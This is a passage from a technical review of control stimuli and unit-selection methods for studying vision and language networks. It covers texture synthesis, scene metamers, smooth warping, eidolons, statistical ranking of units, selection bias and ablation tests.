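T − P is a clean comparison only if T and P have the same spectrum. Matching Gram matrices doesn't guarantee this, but researchers can match the spectrum as well. What I − T measures depends on the synthesis, because "arrangement" means whatever is too large for the synthesis to preserve. That includes almost every contour when the patches are three pixels wide, but may include only the relation between a dog's head and its body when they are 124 pixels wide. A report of I − T therefore needs to state the layers and the pooling area.

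Photographs of textures such as gravel or bark can be used to check the synthesis. Rearranging a texture gives more of the same texture, so I − T should be close to zero for these photographs. If a unit still responds more to real gravel than to synthesised gravel, the difference probably comes from a fault in the synthesis. Subtracting this difference from I − T for objects removes the fault's contribution if the fault is equally bad in both. It may be worse for objects, since scenes with objects are usually harder to match.

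### Can people tell the difference?

Metamers are physically different images that look the same to a viewer. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli (2011) tried to make metamers of whole scenes by pooling texture statistics over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. The scale factor is a region's diameter divided by that distance, so at a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees across. People could not tell two synthesised images apart up to a scale of about 0.5, roughly that of receptive fields in V2. Other researchers took this to mean that peripheral vision represents the world as something like texture.

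Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, noticed that the participants had never seen the original scenes. Two images of white noise are also hard to tell apart, but nobody would confuse either with a photograph. Wallis and colleagues therefore compared synthesised images both with each other and with the original scenes. People saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would give one correct answer in three. The table shows the critical scale, which is the largest scale at which people could not tell the images apart, with 95% credible intervals.

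| Comparison | Ten scene-like images | Ten texture-like images |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised with synthesised | 0.28 (0.21–0.36) | 0.37 (0.27–0.50) |
| Original with synthesised | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.36 (0.29–0.43) |

At a scale of 0.5, everyone could distinguish originals from synthesised images well above chance. The scene-like images contained faces, buildings and long edges, among other things, while the texture-like ones had large areas of grass, gravel or fur. In comparisons with the originals, the two groups differed by 0.13 (0.06 to 0.22), which suggests that layout matters most in images with objects and boundaries. The value of 0.22 is an extrapolation, because people still did better than chance on scenes at 0.25, the smallest scale the researchers could generate. A second version, using features from a convolutional network, also failed to produce metamers.

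The result is strong evidence against this particular model of peripheral vision, but weaker evidence against summary statistics in general. The journal's reviewers pointed out, in comments published with *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, that the failure could depend on details such as how region size changes with distance.

The brain areas usually credited with recognising objects may not represent the arrangement of an object's features in an obvious way. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) compared natural pictures of objects with synthesised images that had similar features in scrambled arrangements. People could easily pick out the natural picture. Activity in human category-selective areas distinguished between categories but did not single out the natural picture. A model of the macaque's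 inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing, and networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs also did not single it out.

Jagadeesh and Gardner conclude that these areas provide a set of complex, texture-like features that other processes can use. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from macaques that fit this view. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex grouped objects by texture more than by shape, about as much as networks did. However, the natural picture was easier to identify when the responses were read out with weights chosen separately for each image. This suggests that information about arrangement is present but hard to extract with one general rule, so a small I − T does not show that it is absent.

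### Controls made by the network under test

Textures can be synthesised by matching VGG-19's channel statistics up to the fourth pooling layer. If VGG-19's channels then respond about as strongly to these textures as to the intact photographs, that is mostly because the method changed the pixels until they did. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores arrangement.

The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix fix each channel's sum of squared activations, but not the activation of any single unit. In the earlier example, the unit at the first position of F₁ goes from 1 to 2 after the shuffle. Over hundreds of photographs with objects in different places, though, such changes tend to average out, so the unit's mean response will be similar in the two conditions.

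This circularity also affects similar networks, though less strongly, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar features. Textures that match one network may therefore partly match another. Jagadeesh and Gardner made their images with Gatys and colleagues' method, so this objection applies more to their results for ImageNet networks than to their results for people.

Gatys and colleagues have evidence that avoids the problem because it involves no synthesised images. They calculated Gram matrices for ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier to name the objects from those matrices. Using the fifth pooling layer, the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Almost all the information the network needs for this task therefore remains when positions are discarded.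 However, the classifier was newly trained, so the original network's final layers may still use position.

To avoid circularity, researchers usually synthesise images with one model and test another. If the second model also responds equally to intact and synthesised images, the procedure did not force it to. A difference is harder to interpret, because the second model may be sensitive to arrangement or may use features that the first model never matched. Such mismatches can be large. When Gatys and colleagues synthesised textures with a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, the textures were worse and had a faint grid over them, which a unit in another model could easily respond to.

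Researchers can separate the two explanations by calculating the second model's own Gram matrices for both sets of images. If the matrices are close, the model's features match and the remaining difference is probably due to arrangement. If they are far apart, I − T includes a difference in features.

The choice of synthesising network also affects how well the control works for people. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, grouped 5,640 texture images by their Gram matrices in 12 networks and compared the groups with 47 classes that people had labelled. Perfect agreement would have given about 5.5 bits of information about the class. The best networks gave about 2.7 bits, enough to sort the images into six or seven equal groups. The matrices may contain more information than this, because the grouping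 used only overall distance and was not trained on the labels.

They also found no significant correlation with Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03. With 12 networks, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 would have been significant, so a modest relationship is possible. Still, the results give little reason to assume that textures from the most brain-like network will suit human viewers.

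Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics are an alternative because they were not learned from photographs of objects. Untrained networks are another. Gatys and colleagues found that VGG-19 with random weights could not synthesise textures, but *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) succeeded with simpler random networks. The paper suggests that the earlier attempt may have failed because the optimisation stopped too soon, which it prevented by multiplying the mismatch by 10 million. Random filters share no training with the network under test, so any match between the two comes from the images and the general design of convolutional networks.

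## Smoothly warped images

A smooth warp bends an object's outline but keeps it in one piece, whereas block scrambling, phase scrambling and texture synthesis all break it up. In a strongly warped image, a dog no longer looks like a dog, but it still looks like a single furry thing on a lawn.

Mathematicians call such a warp a diffeomorphism. *CoRLD* (2025), a paper on representing shapes in images, gives the standard definition, which is a smooth mapping that pairs each point of the original with exactly one point of the result and has a smooth inverse. Because the pairing is one-to-one, the warp cannot fold the image so that two points land in the same place, and because it is smooth, it cannot tear a gap between neighbouring points.

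### Building the warp

Bobby Stojanoski and Rhodri Cusack introduced the usual method for making control images this way in *Time to wave good-bye to phase scrambling* (2014). It works roughly as follows:

1. Take a set of two-dimensional cosine waves with only a few cycles across the image, and give each a random amplitude and phase.
2. Add the waves to get a horizontal displacement for every point. Use a second random set for the vertical displacements.
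3. Scale both sets down so that one step moves each point only a short way.
4. Move every point, then look up the displacement at its new position and move it again.
5. Stop at the chosen strength.

For an image N pixels wide and N high, the horizontal displacement can take the form

u(x, y) = sum over i and j of a_ij × cos(2πix/N + α_ij) × cos(2πjy/N + β_ij)

where i and j count the cycles across and down the image, a_ij are the random amplitudes, and α_ij and β_ij are the random phases. The vertical displacement v(x, y) has the same form with its own random numbers. One step moves the point (x, y) to

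(x + εu(x, y), y + εv(x, y))

where ε is a small number. Saving the image after different numbers of steps gives a control hierarchy in which each level continues the warp of the level before.

### Why the steps are small

Suppose two points lie at positions 10 and 12 on a line. The flow pushes the point at 10 to the right by 5 and the point at 12 by only 1, and its strength falls linearly with position, reaching zero at 12.5. Applying the whole displacement at once sends the points to 15 and 13. They have swapped order, so the image has folded over itself.

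If we divide the displacement into ten steps, the first moves the points to 10.5 and 12.1. The flow is weaker at 10.5 than at 10, so the next step moves the first point only 0.4 places. Each step shrinks the gap to 80% of its previous size. After ten steps the points lie at about 12.23 and 12.45, very close together but still in the right order.

A step along a line preserves the order of the points if the slope of the displacement stays above −1. The slope in the example is −2 for the single large step and −0.2 for each small one. If no step causes a fold, neither does the whole sequence, because undoing the steps in reverse order restores the original. As the steps get smaller, the procedure approaches the one in *CoRLD*, in which points move continuously along a fixed velocity field.

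Warping an image in many small steps blurs fine detail, because points rarely land exactly on the pixel grid and a program has to estimate pixel values by averaging neighbours at each step. Moving the row [0, 0, 4, 0, 0] one place to the right in a single step gives [0, 0, 0, 4, 0], but two half-steps with averaging give [0, 0, 1, 2, 1]. After many such steps, a unit that responds to fine detail would distinguish intact from warped images by the blur rather than the warping. A program can avoid most of the blur by adding up the displacements first and sampling the original image only once.

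### The case for warping

Stojanoski and Cusack argue that phase, block and texture scrambling all change image properties that early vision responds to. A weaker response to a scrambled image might therefore come from those changes rather than from a loss of recognition. They consider a smooth warp the better control because it makes an object unrecognizable while keeping these properties closer to the original.

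The problem they describe appears in early visual areas, which responded more strongly to Coggan and colleagues' phase-scrambled images than to the intact ones. Researchers have adopted warping for other practical reasons. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* used pictures of 180 household objects on white backgrounds and chose warping over phase scrambling because warping changes only the object. *The extraction of natural scene gist in visual crowding* used both methods to scramble the pictures surrounding a target scene, in case phase scrambling distorted their basic visual properties.

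A warp changes some of what early vision responds to. It rotates edges, and where it stretches the image by a quarter, stripes 8 pixels apart end up 10 pixels apart. This moves contrast to other orientations and spatial frequencies, whereas phase scrambling leaves the amplitude spectrum unchanged until the final rescaling.

In a convolutional network, whether the phase-scrambled or the warped image better matches the original can change within the first layer. Apart from border effects, a filter's average squared output over a greyscale image depends only on the image's Fourier amplitudes, so phase scrambling preserves it exactly. The network then usually sets negative outputs to zero, after which the average also depends on how the outputs are distributed. An image with a few sharp edges produces a few large outputs, while phase-scrambled noise produces many moderate ones. A warped image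 keeps its edges, so it may well match the original more closely after this step.

### Warping and block scrambling in the brain

Freud and colleagues ran the two methods as separate experiments, each with 11 people and five levels of distortion.

| | Block scrambling | Smooth warping |
|---|---|---|
| Source pictures | 160 | 320 |
| Levels | Intact; 4, 16, 64 and 256 tiles | Intact; 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps |
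| Versions of each object shown to one person | All five | One |

Half of the pictures in each experiment were tools and half were other everyday objects. In the scanner, people saw each picture for 600 milliseconds and pressed a button when a cross in the centre changed colour, which they could do without recognising the picture. Two or three weeks later, they saw the pictures again and named them aloud. One person in the warping experiment missed this session.

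Freud and colleagues fitted a line to the response of each small volume of visual cortex across the five levels, from most distorted to intact. A positive slope means the response grows as the object becomes more complete. In both experiments, the slope rose from the back of the brain towards the areas that respond to objects, then fell in areas further forward. This happened along both the lower (ventral) pathway, traditionally associated with recognition, and the upper (dorsal) pathway, associated more with guiding action.

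The positive slopes were smaller on average with warping. They were particularly flat around the lateral occipital cortex, on the outer side of the ventral pathway, where activity stayed similar as the warp grew stronger. Freud and colleagues conclude that this region represents the presence of a well-defined shape rather than the object's identity.

The naming results are evidence against the alternative explanation that the warped objects were easier to recognise. Accuracy fell with distortion in both experiments, but at the three strongest levels people named fewer warped objects than block-scrambled ones. However, people in the block experiment had seen every object at every level, including intact, so they may have named some scrambled pictures from memory. Freud and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing the two sets of scores.

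The levels of distortion are also not equivalent. Eight steps of warping need not change a picture as much as cutting it into 256 tiles, and a weaker manipulation would produce a flatter slope anywhere. On Freud and colleagues' measure of similarity to the original pictures, where 1 means identical pixels, warped pictures scored 0.87 and block-scrambled ones 0.70. This measure favours warping because a warped object stays roughly where it was, while shuffled tiles scatter over a white background. But the warped pictures also kept more of their outlines and had slightly more uniform texture. Freud and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the difference between the experiments to outline alone, and call their interpretation of the dorsal pathway speculative.

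Comparing patterns of activity within each region tests more directly whether warping leaves early vision undisturbed. If a region is sensitive to the amount of distortion, pictures at neighbouring levels should produce more similar patterns than pictures at distant levels. Early visual areas showed this relationship with both block scrambling and warping, though more weakly with warping. So warping disturbed early vision less than block scrambling did, but it did not hold early vision constant.

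### What intact minus warped measures

Let I, D and B be a unit's mean responses to intact, warped and block-scrambled versions of the same photographs. The difference I − D is meant to isolate recognisable shape, with local colour, texture and the presence of an object roughly constant. Three invented units show what it can and can't distinguish:

| Unit responds to | I | D | B | I − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
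| Any large closed outline | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Dogs | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Straight edges | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

The dog unit and the straight-edge unit have the same I − D, even though the straight-edge unit recognises nothing. Block scrambling separates them because many straight edges survive inside the tiles. Using both controls is therefore better than using either alone, provided the tiles are large enough to contain the edges and the false edges at their borders add little to the response.

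Straight lines complicate comparisons between categories. Warping bends the straight sides of a building into curves, whereas an animal's back is curved both before and after. A network that relies on straight lines would therefore appear more sensitive to the shape of buildings than of animals, even if it recognised both equally well from their parts. A warped animal may also look like an animal still, perhaps of an unfamiliar species, so the same amount of warping can leave more category information in one set of pictures than in another.

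Another way to check I − D is to warp objects that nobody could recognise in the first place. *Preserving Harmonic Structure in FPVS‐Oddball* (2026) recorded brain responses from 19 people who saw streams of warped objects with occasional intact ones among them. In a second condition, the people saw AI-generated pseudo-objects, with mostly warped pictures and occasional unwarped ones. Pseudo-objects have texture, edges and a coherent shape but no familiar identity. Writing Iₚ and Dₚ for the responses to unwarped and warped pseudo-objects, the quantity

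(I − D) − (Iₚ − Dₚ)

removes whatever warping does to lines, curves and texture, provided that it does the same to both kinds of picture. What remains is a better candidate for recognition than I − D. Researchers could use the same design on a vision network without changing the pictures.

Researchers usually choose a warp strong enough that people can no longer name the object, but a network may fail at a weaker or stronger warp. If the network already recognises nothing at two steps, the difference between two steps and eight gives no information about recognition in that network. If it still recognises objects at eight steps, a small I − D may only mean that the warp was too weak.

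*Seeing eye-to-eye* (2020) compared people with image classifiers on ordinary pictures and three strengths of shape distortion. At the mildest strength, median accuracy was 76.2% for the network GoogLeNet and 81.0% for people. Human accuracy fell significantly at each step, but the networks' accuracy did not differ significantly between consecutive levels. This is weak evidence that the networks declined more gradually, because the reported statistics imply that the study tested only three. The four levels had the same order of accuracy for all three networks, but with so few networks, a test of neighbouring levels had almost no chance of reaching significance. Measuring each network's accuracy across many warp strengths would give a more useful comparison.

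### Small warps and trained networks

Before researchers used warps as controls for networks, they used them to study why networks work at all. One idea was that a good image classifier learns to ignore small, smooth deformations, since a slightly bent cat is still a cat. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested this with random warps of controlled size. With horizontal and vertical positions s and t running from 0 to 1, their horizontal displacement is

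τ(s, t) = sum over i and j of C_ij × sin(iπs) × sin(jπt)

The vertical displacement has the same form. The sines are zero at the borders, so the edges of the image do not move. Each C_ij is a random number with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so a larger T gives a stronger warp. The sum includes only waves with i² + j² ≤ c², so a larger c allows finer ripples.

Petrini and colleagues applied the displacement in one step, so they had to keep it small to avoid folds. They required the average squared slope of the displacement, (π³/8) × c² × T, to be much less than 1. For a picture 32 pixels wide and a typical displacement of one pixel at the centre, their approximate formulas give about 0.04 when c is 3 and 0.4 when c is 15. Fine ripples therefore bring a warp much closer to folding, even when they move the pixels no further.

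Networks can differ in how much they respond to any change, so Petrini and colleagues divided the effect of a warp by the effect of random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount:

R = typical squared change in output after a warp / typical squared change after noise

If a warp changes the output by 2 and noise changes it by 10, R is 2²/10² = 0.04. In untrained networks, R was close to 1, so they were about as sensitive to smooth warps as to noise. Training reduced R to between 0.01 and 0.1 in most tests of the two best designs, and the reduction built up gradually across layers. A simple network without convolutions became more sensitive to warps, relative to noise, during training.

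Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation between R and the error rate was 0.97. The error rate was roughly 0.2 × √R, which gives 10% for an R of 0.25 and 2% for an R of 0.01. Sensitivity to warps, before dividing by sensitivity to noise, did not correlate strongly with performance. The correlation with R doesn't prove that ignoring warps improves classification, since more and better training could produce both. For example, EfficientNetB0 improved on both R and error rate when it started from weights trained on ImageNet.

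The designs ranged from early convolutional networks to EfficientNets and did not include vision transformers, so the formula may not hold for current systems. A one-pixel displacement is also far too small to make an object unrecognisable. Petrini and colleagues' results still give a reason to measure several strengths of warp in every layer. Relative to noise, a weak warp may change early layers more than late ones, because training has made the late layers less sensitive to it, while a warp strong enough to make the object unrecognisable may change the late layers more.

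### Eidolons

A warp moves the coarse shape and fine detail at each point together. *Eidolons* (Koenderink, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general algorithm that disrupts image structure across positions and spatial scales, with adjustable settings for each. If coarse and fine structure move separately, sharp edges break up, because they need contrast at several scales in the same place. Depending on the settings, the resulting images, called eidolons, can resemble a gentle warp or something closer to a loose scatter of features. The paper uses them to illustrate tarachopic amblyopia, a visual disorder in which people see a scrambled image.

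Two methods of distorting an image may not distort it equally at the same numerical setting. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* (2026) shifted the features of letters by random distances in two ways, one meant to imitate scrambling in the cortex and the other scrambling at an earlier stage. The spread of the shifts, in degrees of visual angle, set the strength of both. To find out which settings matched, the researchers asked people to adjust one kind of scrambled letter until it looked as scrambled as the other. *Human visual performance for identifying letters affected by physiologically-inspired scrambling*, from the same project, used a separate convolutional network trained on each kind of scrambling as a benchmark. Relative to these networks, eight people did better with the early-stage scrambling than with the cortical kind.

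## Selecting units from a contrast and testing them on new stimuli

Finding units with a localizer and testing them takes six steps:

1. Run the network on every stimulus and record the activations.
2. Pool the activations over tokens or image positions, so that each unit has one number per stimulus.
3. Calculate a statistic that compares the unit's numbers in the two conditions.
4. Rank the units by that statistic.
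5. Select the units above a cut-off.
6. Test the selected units on other stimuli, or silence them and see what the network can no longer do.

If the cut-off is a fixed percentage, the first five steps always select some units, even in a network where no unit has a real preference. Evidence that the selected units have a real preference has to come from the sixth step.

### Scoring each unit

The pooling rule can determine whether a unit appears to respond at all. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 at one token of a twelve-token sentence and 0 at the others. Its average is 0.5 and its maximum is 6, but its activation at the last token is 0 unless the response falls there. The maximum can catch brief responses, but it tends to rise with length because a longer string has more chances to produce a high value. In a convolutional network, researchers can also pool over a whole channel. A channel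 that responds to dogs then has a high maximum wherever the dog appears in the image, while a single position in that channel responds only when the dog covers it.

The usual statistic for comparing two conditions is Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to the target and the control, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Welch's version allows the variance to differ between the two conditions, which is useful because responses to nonwords may vary more or less than responses to sentences.

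A high t can come from a large difference or from a large number of stimuli. To measure the difference alone, researchers can use d′ (d-prime), which divides it by the typical standard deviation:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Suppose a unit has a mean of 1.2 for sentences and 0.9 for nonword lists, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2. Its d′ is 0.3/1.02, or about 0.29. Its t is 3.22 with 240 stimuli per condition, but would be 1.02 with 24. When both conditions have n stimuli, t = d′ × √(n/2), so the two statistics rank units identically within one experiment, but the same d′ gives a different t in experiments of different sizes.

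Welch's t treats the conditions as unrelated samples, although many controls come in pairs, such as a sentence and its shuffled version. Suppose a unit's activation has a standard deviation of about 1 across sentences, but is on average 0.1 higher for a grammatical sentence than for its ungrammatical partner, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. With 500 pairs, Welch's t is about 1.6. A paired test, which uses the variability of the differences instead, gives about 11. Welch's t can therefore rank a unit low even if its preference is very consistent, when that preference is small.

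The ranking statistic also limits what kind of unit researchers can find. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 language models for neurons that respond to the size of a number, using prompts such as "The number is 17". When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted the responses, the top neurons' responses all rose or fell steadily. When they fitted a curve instead, up to 43% of the top 30 neurons in a model had bell-shaped responses that peaked at a middle number. With graded controls, a straight-line ranking could also miss units that respond most to intermediate levels of scrambling, as brain area V4 does.

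### Signed and absolute activations

Three invented units show why it matters whether researchers keep or ignore the sign of an activation:

| Unit | Target | Control | Difference in signed activation | Difference in absolute activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −5 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |

A signed ranking puts C first and B last. An absolute ranking ties A and B and misses C, even though C distinguishes the conditions better than either. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses absolute activations, while *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) ranks signed activations.

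Neither choice is clearly right for the output of a transformer block, where a negative number can affect later blocks as much as a positive one. Absolute activations suit an experiment that later sets units to zero, because they measure how much each unit's value will change. However, zero is not always a unit's normal value. In GPT-2, the mean activation is often far from zero.

Researchers can also keep the signed activations and rank units by the absolute value of t. This would select all three units in the table, but B's signed activation is lower for the target than for the control, so they could no longer say that every selected unit prefers the target.

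### A fixed percentage or a significance threshold

Selecting a fixed percentage of units makes it easy to silence the same share of every network, but the percentage is arbitrary. In a network of 131,072 units, the top 1% contains 1,310 units, whether 12 units really prefer the target or 60,000 do.

The selection also depends on which units are ranked together. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* ranks the outputs of all the blocks together in its main experiments. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, take the top 5% within each module, such as the feed-forward or attention components. Separate quotas prevent one kind of module from filling the whole list, but they also guarantee that every module contributes, so the number of units selected from a module is not evidence that it specialises in grammar.

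The alternative is to select every unit whose preference is statistically significant. With so many units, the ordinary threshold of p < 0.05 is far too generous, because about 6,554 of 131,072 units would pass it by chance alone. Researchers therefore often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected units that have no real preference. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

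1. Sort the p-values of all m units from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th p-value with q × k/m, where q is the false discovery rate the researchers will accept.
3. Find the largest k that meets this limit, and select the first k units.

For example, ten units might have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.024, 0.041, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With q = 0.05, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits rise in steps of 0.005, from 0.005 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The fifth p-value (0.024) is the largest one below its limit (0.025), so the procedure selects the first five units. These include the fourth, even though its p-value (0.021) is above its own limit (0.020). An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would select six units.

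If no unit has a real preference, this procedure selects nothing about 95% of the time, whereas selecting a fixed percentage always returns the same number of units. But significance depends on the number of stimuli. A unit with a d′ of 0.1 has an expected t of about 1.1 with 240 stimuli per condition and 7.1 with 10,000. Few units respond in exactly the same way to sentences and nonwords, so most units in a network could reach significance in a large enough experiment. A sensible compromise is to require both significance and a minimum d′, report how many units pass, and select a fixed number only when comparing the effects of silencing the selected units.

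### Selection bias

Suppose none of the 131,072 units in a network actually responds differently, on average, to sentences and nonword lists, and researchers test it with 240 stimuli of each kind. The units' t values still vary by chance, roughly in a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the units vary independently, about 1% of them have a t above 2.33. The researchers select these 1,310 units, whose average t is about 2.67. This corresponds to a d′ of 2.67/√120, so the units appear to respond about 0.24 standard deviations more strongly to sentences.

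On 240 new stimuli of each kind, the same units have an average t near 0. They ranked in the top 1% because of chance differences in their responses to the first stimuli, and those differences don't carry over to new stimuli. Plotting the selected units' responses to the original stimuli would show what looks like a convincing preference for sentences, even though the network has no such preference.

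The problem is worse with fewer stimuli. With 10 per condition, the top 1% of units with no preference have an average t of about 3.0 and an apparent d′ of more than 1.3, which many researchers would call a very large effect.

Where units do have real preferences, selection exaggerates them. If real preferences and chance errors both follow bell curves around zero, the expected effect in new data is

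new effect = observed effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the real preferences across units and E is the variance of the errors. When the two are equal, half of the observed effect disappears. Wu and colleagues report a clear case, from neurons selected for their responses to a concept. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 in the data they used for selection and about 2 in held-out data. By the usual interpretation of d′, a cut-off halfway between the conditions would sort 99.9% of stimuli correctly in the first case and 84% in the second. The neurons were still selective on average, but for several concepts the held-out value was below what made-up concepts could produce.

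Researchers need to test the selected units on new sentences or pictures, because the selection can depend on which ones they happened to choose the first time. In brain imaging, repeating a measurement with the same stimuli gives some protection against noise, because people's responses vary from one scan to the next. Repetition doesn't help with a network, which normally gives exactly the same activations each time.

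The same bias affects any choice researchers make by looking at results, including the layer, the pooling rule and the percentage. Wu and colleagues added a concept's direction to a model's activations to influence its output. They chose the best combination of layer and strength using three-quarters of their concepts and measured its effect on the rest.

### What new stimuli can rule out

Researchers can test the selected units on three kinds of new stimuli, each of which addresses a different doubt.

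| Test stimuli | What a successful test makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same two conditions | The units were selected by chance | Any consistent difference between the conditions, such as length |
| A new set with other low-level properties | The units respond to something peculiar to the first set | Anything that both sets share |
| Intermediate conditions not used for selection | Explanations that predict a different order of responses | Explanations that predict the same order |

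The simplest way to test units on new items is to split the stimuli in half, select units with one half and measure their responses to the other. Researchers can then swap the halves and average the results. All versions of an item should stay in the same half. If a sentence is used to select units and its shuffled version appears in the test, the test contains words that influenced the selection.

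Researchers should use the number of stimuli, not the number of units, as the sample size when they calculate significance. A thousand selected units responding to the same 120 sentences do not provide a thousand independent results, because one unusual sentence can affect all of them. Researchers can avoid this mistake by averaging the selected units' responses to each sentence, then comparing the averages across sentences.

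In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether two halves of their data would select the same units. They used BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the top 1% of units using each half of the pairs separately, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Averaged across the models, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected from random selection.

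As another control, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the selection. The overlap was 1.03%. This is good evidence that the original overlap does not come from a few units with unusually large or variable activations, because those units would have been selected from both halves again. It is weaker evidence against the influence of other differences between the two kinds of sentence. If the ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon also tended to contain rarer word pairs, units sensitive to rare pairs would be selected from both halves of the real data, but relabelling would remove that difference along with the grammatical one.

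Stimuli with different low-level properties address this better. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection for two groups of phenomena using sentences from other researchers, which differed in length, number and method of construction. The selected units overlapped with those from BLiMP more than chance would predict (p = 0.03). Wu and colleagues similarly tested the number neurons with bell-shaped response curves by writing the numbers as words ("seventeen") instead of digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between a neuron's responses to the two formats averaged 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In the Qwen models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, so many of those neurons may respond to particular digits rather than to the size of the number. Units in untrained vision networks can also lose their apparent preference when the images change.

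Intermediate conditions, such as word lists and jabberwocky, show which properties of the target stimuli the units respond to. Researchers did not use these conditions to select the units, so the responses to them are free of selection bias. For a fair comparison, the responses to sentences and nonword lists must also come from items that were not used to select the units.

In the network with no real preferences, the apparent effect of 0.24 standard deviations arises because the response to sentences is about 0.12 too high and the response to nonword lists is about 0.12 too low. Word lists and jabberwocky have no such error, so they fall in the middle. Chance alone therefore produces the same order as in the human language areas. Using held-out items for all four conditions removes this false pattern.

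### Testing overlap between sets of units

Researchers can also compare sets of units selected for different capabilities. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the sets for different kinds of grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other but only 6% to 8% with the sets for other phenomena. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within the models.

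Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units that distinguish ordinary sentences from versions with one noun or verb replaced, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar correct. This set shared 13% of its units with the agreement sets. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is close to the lowest of those overlaps and well above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

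Separately trained networks can share units just because they started from the same random weights. Issam and colleagues trained small bilingual models with 15 different first languages and English as the second, to test whether models with similar first languages use the same units for English grammar. To control for the shared starting weights, they ran the same selection on untrained copies and corrected for the overlap they found there. After this correction, models whose first languages had similar syntax still shared more units, provided that English came late enough in training. The relationship was modest, with correlations between syntactic distance and overlap of about −0.25 in the later conditions when the models read English sentences alone.

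### Silencing the selected units

Ablation tests whether the network's performance depends on the selected units. Researchers set these units to zero, or to some typical value, and measure performance. Any damage to a network may reduce its performance, so they compare the result with that of ablating the same number of randomly chosen units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs for each phenomenon to select units and the other half to test the damaged models. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

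| Units silenced | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to a mean activation | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Silencing the selected units has a larger effect than silencing random units in every row, but the gap is smaller when silencing 5% of random units does serious damage. The gap also shrinks when units are set to their mean activations instead of zero. In five of the seven models the mean is almost zero, so the two methods are nearly the same, and the larger effect of random units probably comes mostly from Gemma and GPT-2.

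The average also hides large differences between models. With 1% of units set to zero, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. The result is convincing for Gemma and Mistral but much less so for DeepSeek.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistent a phenomenon's units were and how much ablation hurt performance on it (R = 0.164, p = 0.184). The weak trend in their data was for phenomena with more consistent units to be hurt less. Finding the same units twice therefore does not show that they are important.

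The timing of the measurement may be part of the reason. Suppose a model reads "the keys are here" and "the keys is here" from left to right. Its activations are identical through "keys", and its preference for "are" over "is" comes from its activations at that word. The contrast uses activations at the last word, so it can find units that respond to an error and miss units that help predict the correct verb. Silencing a unit throughout the sentence affects both kinds of processing, so a unit selected at the last word may affect the prediction because of what it does earlier, or hardly affect it at all.

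### Stronger comparisons than random units

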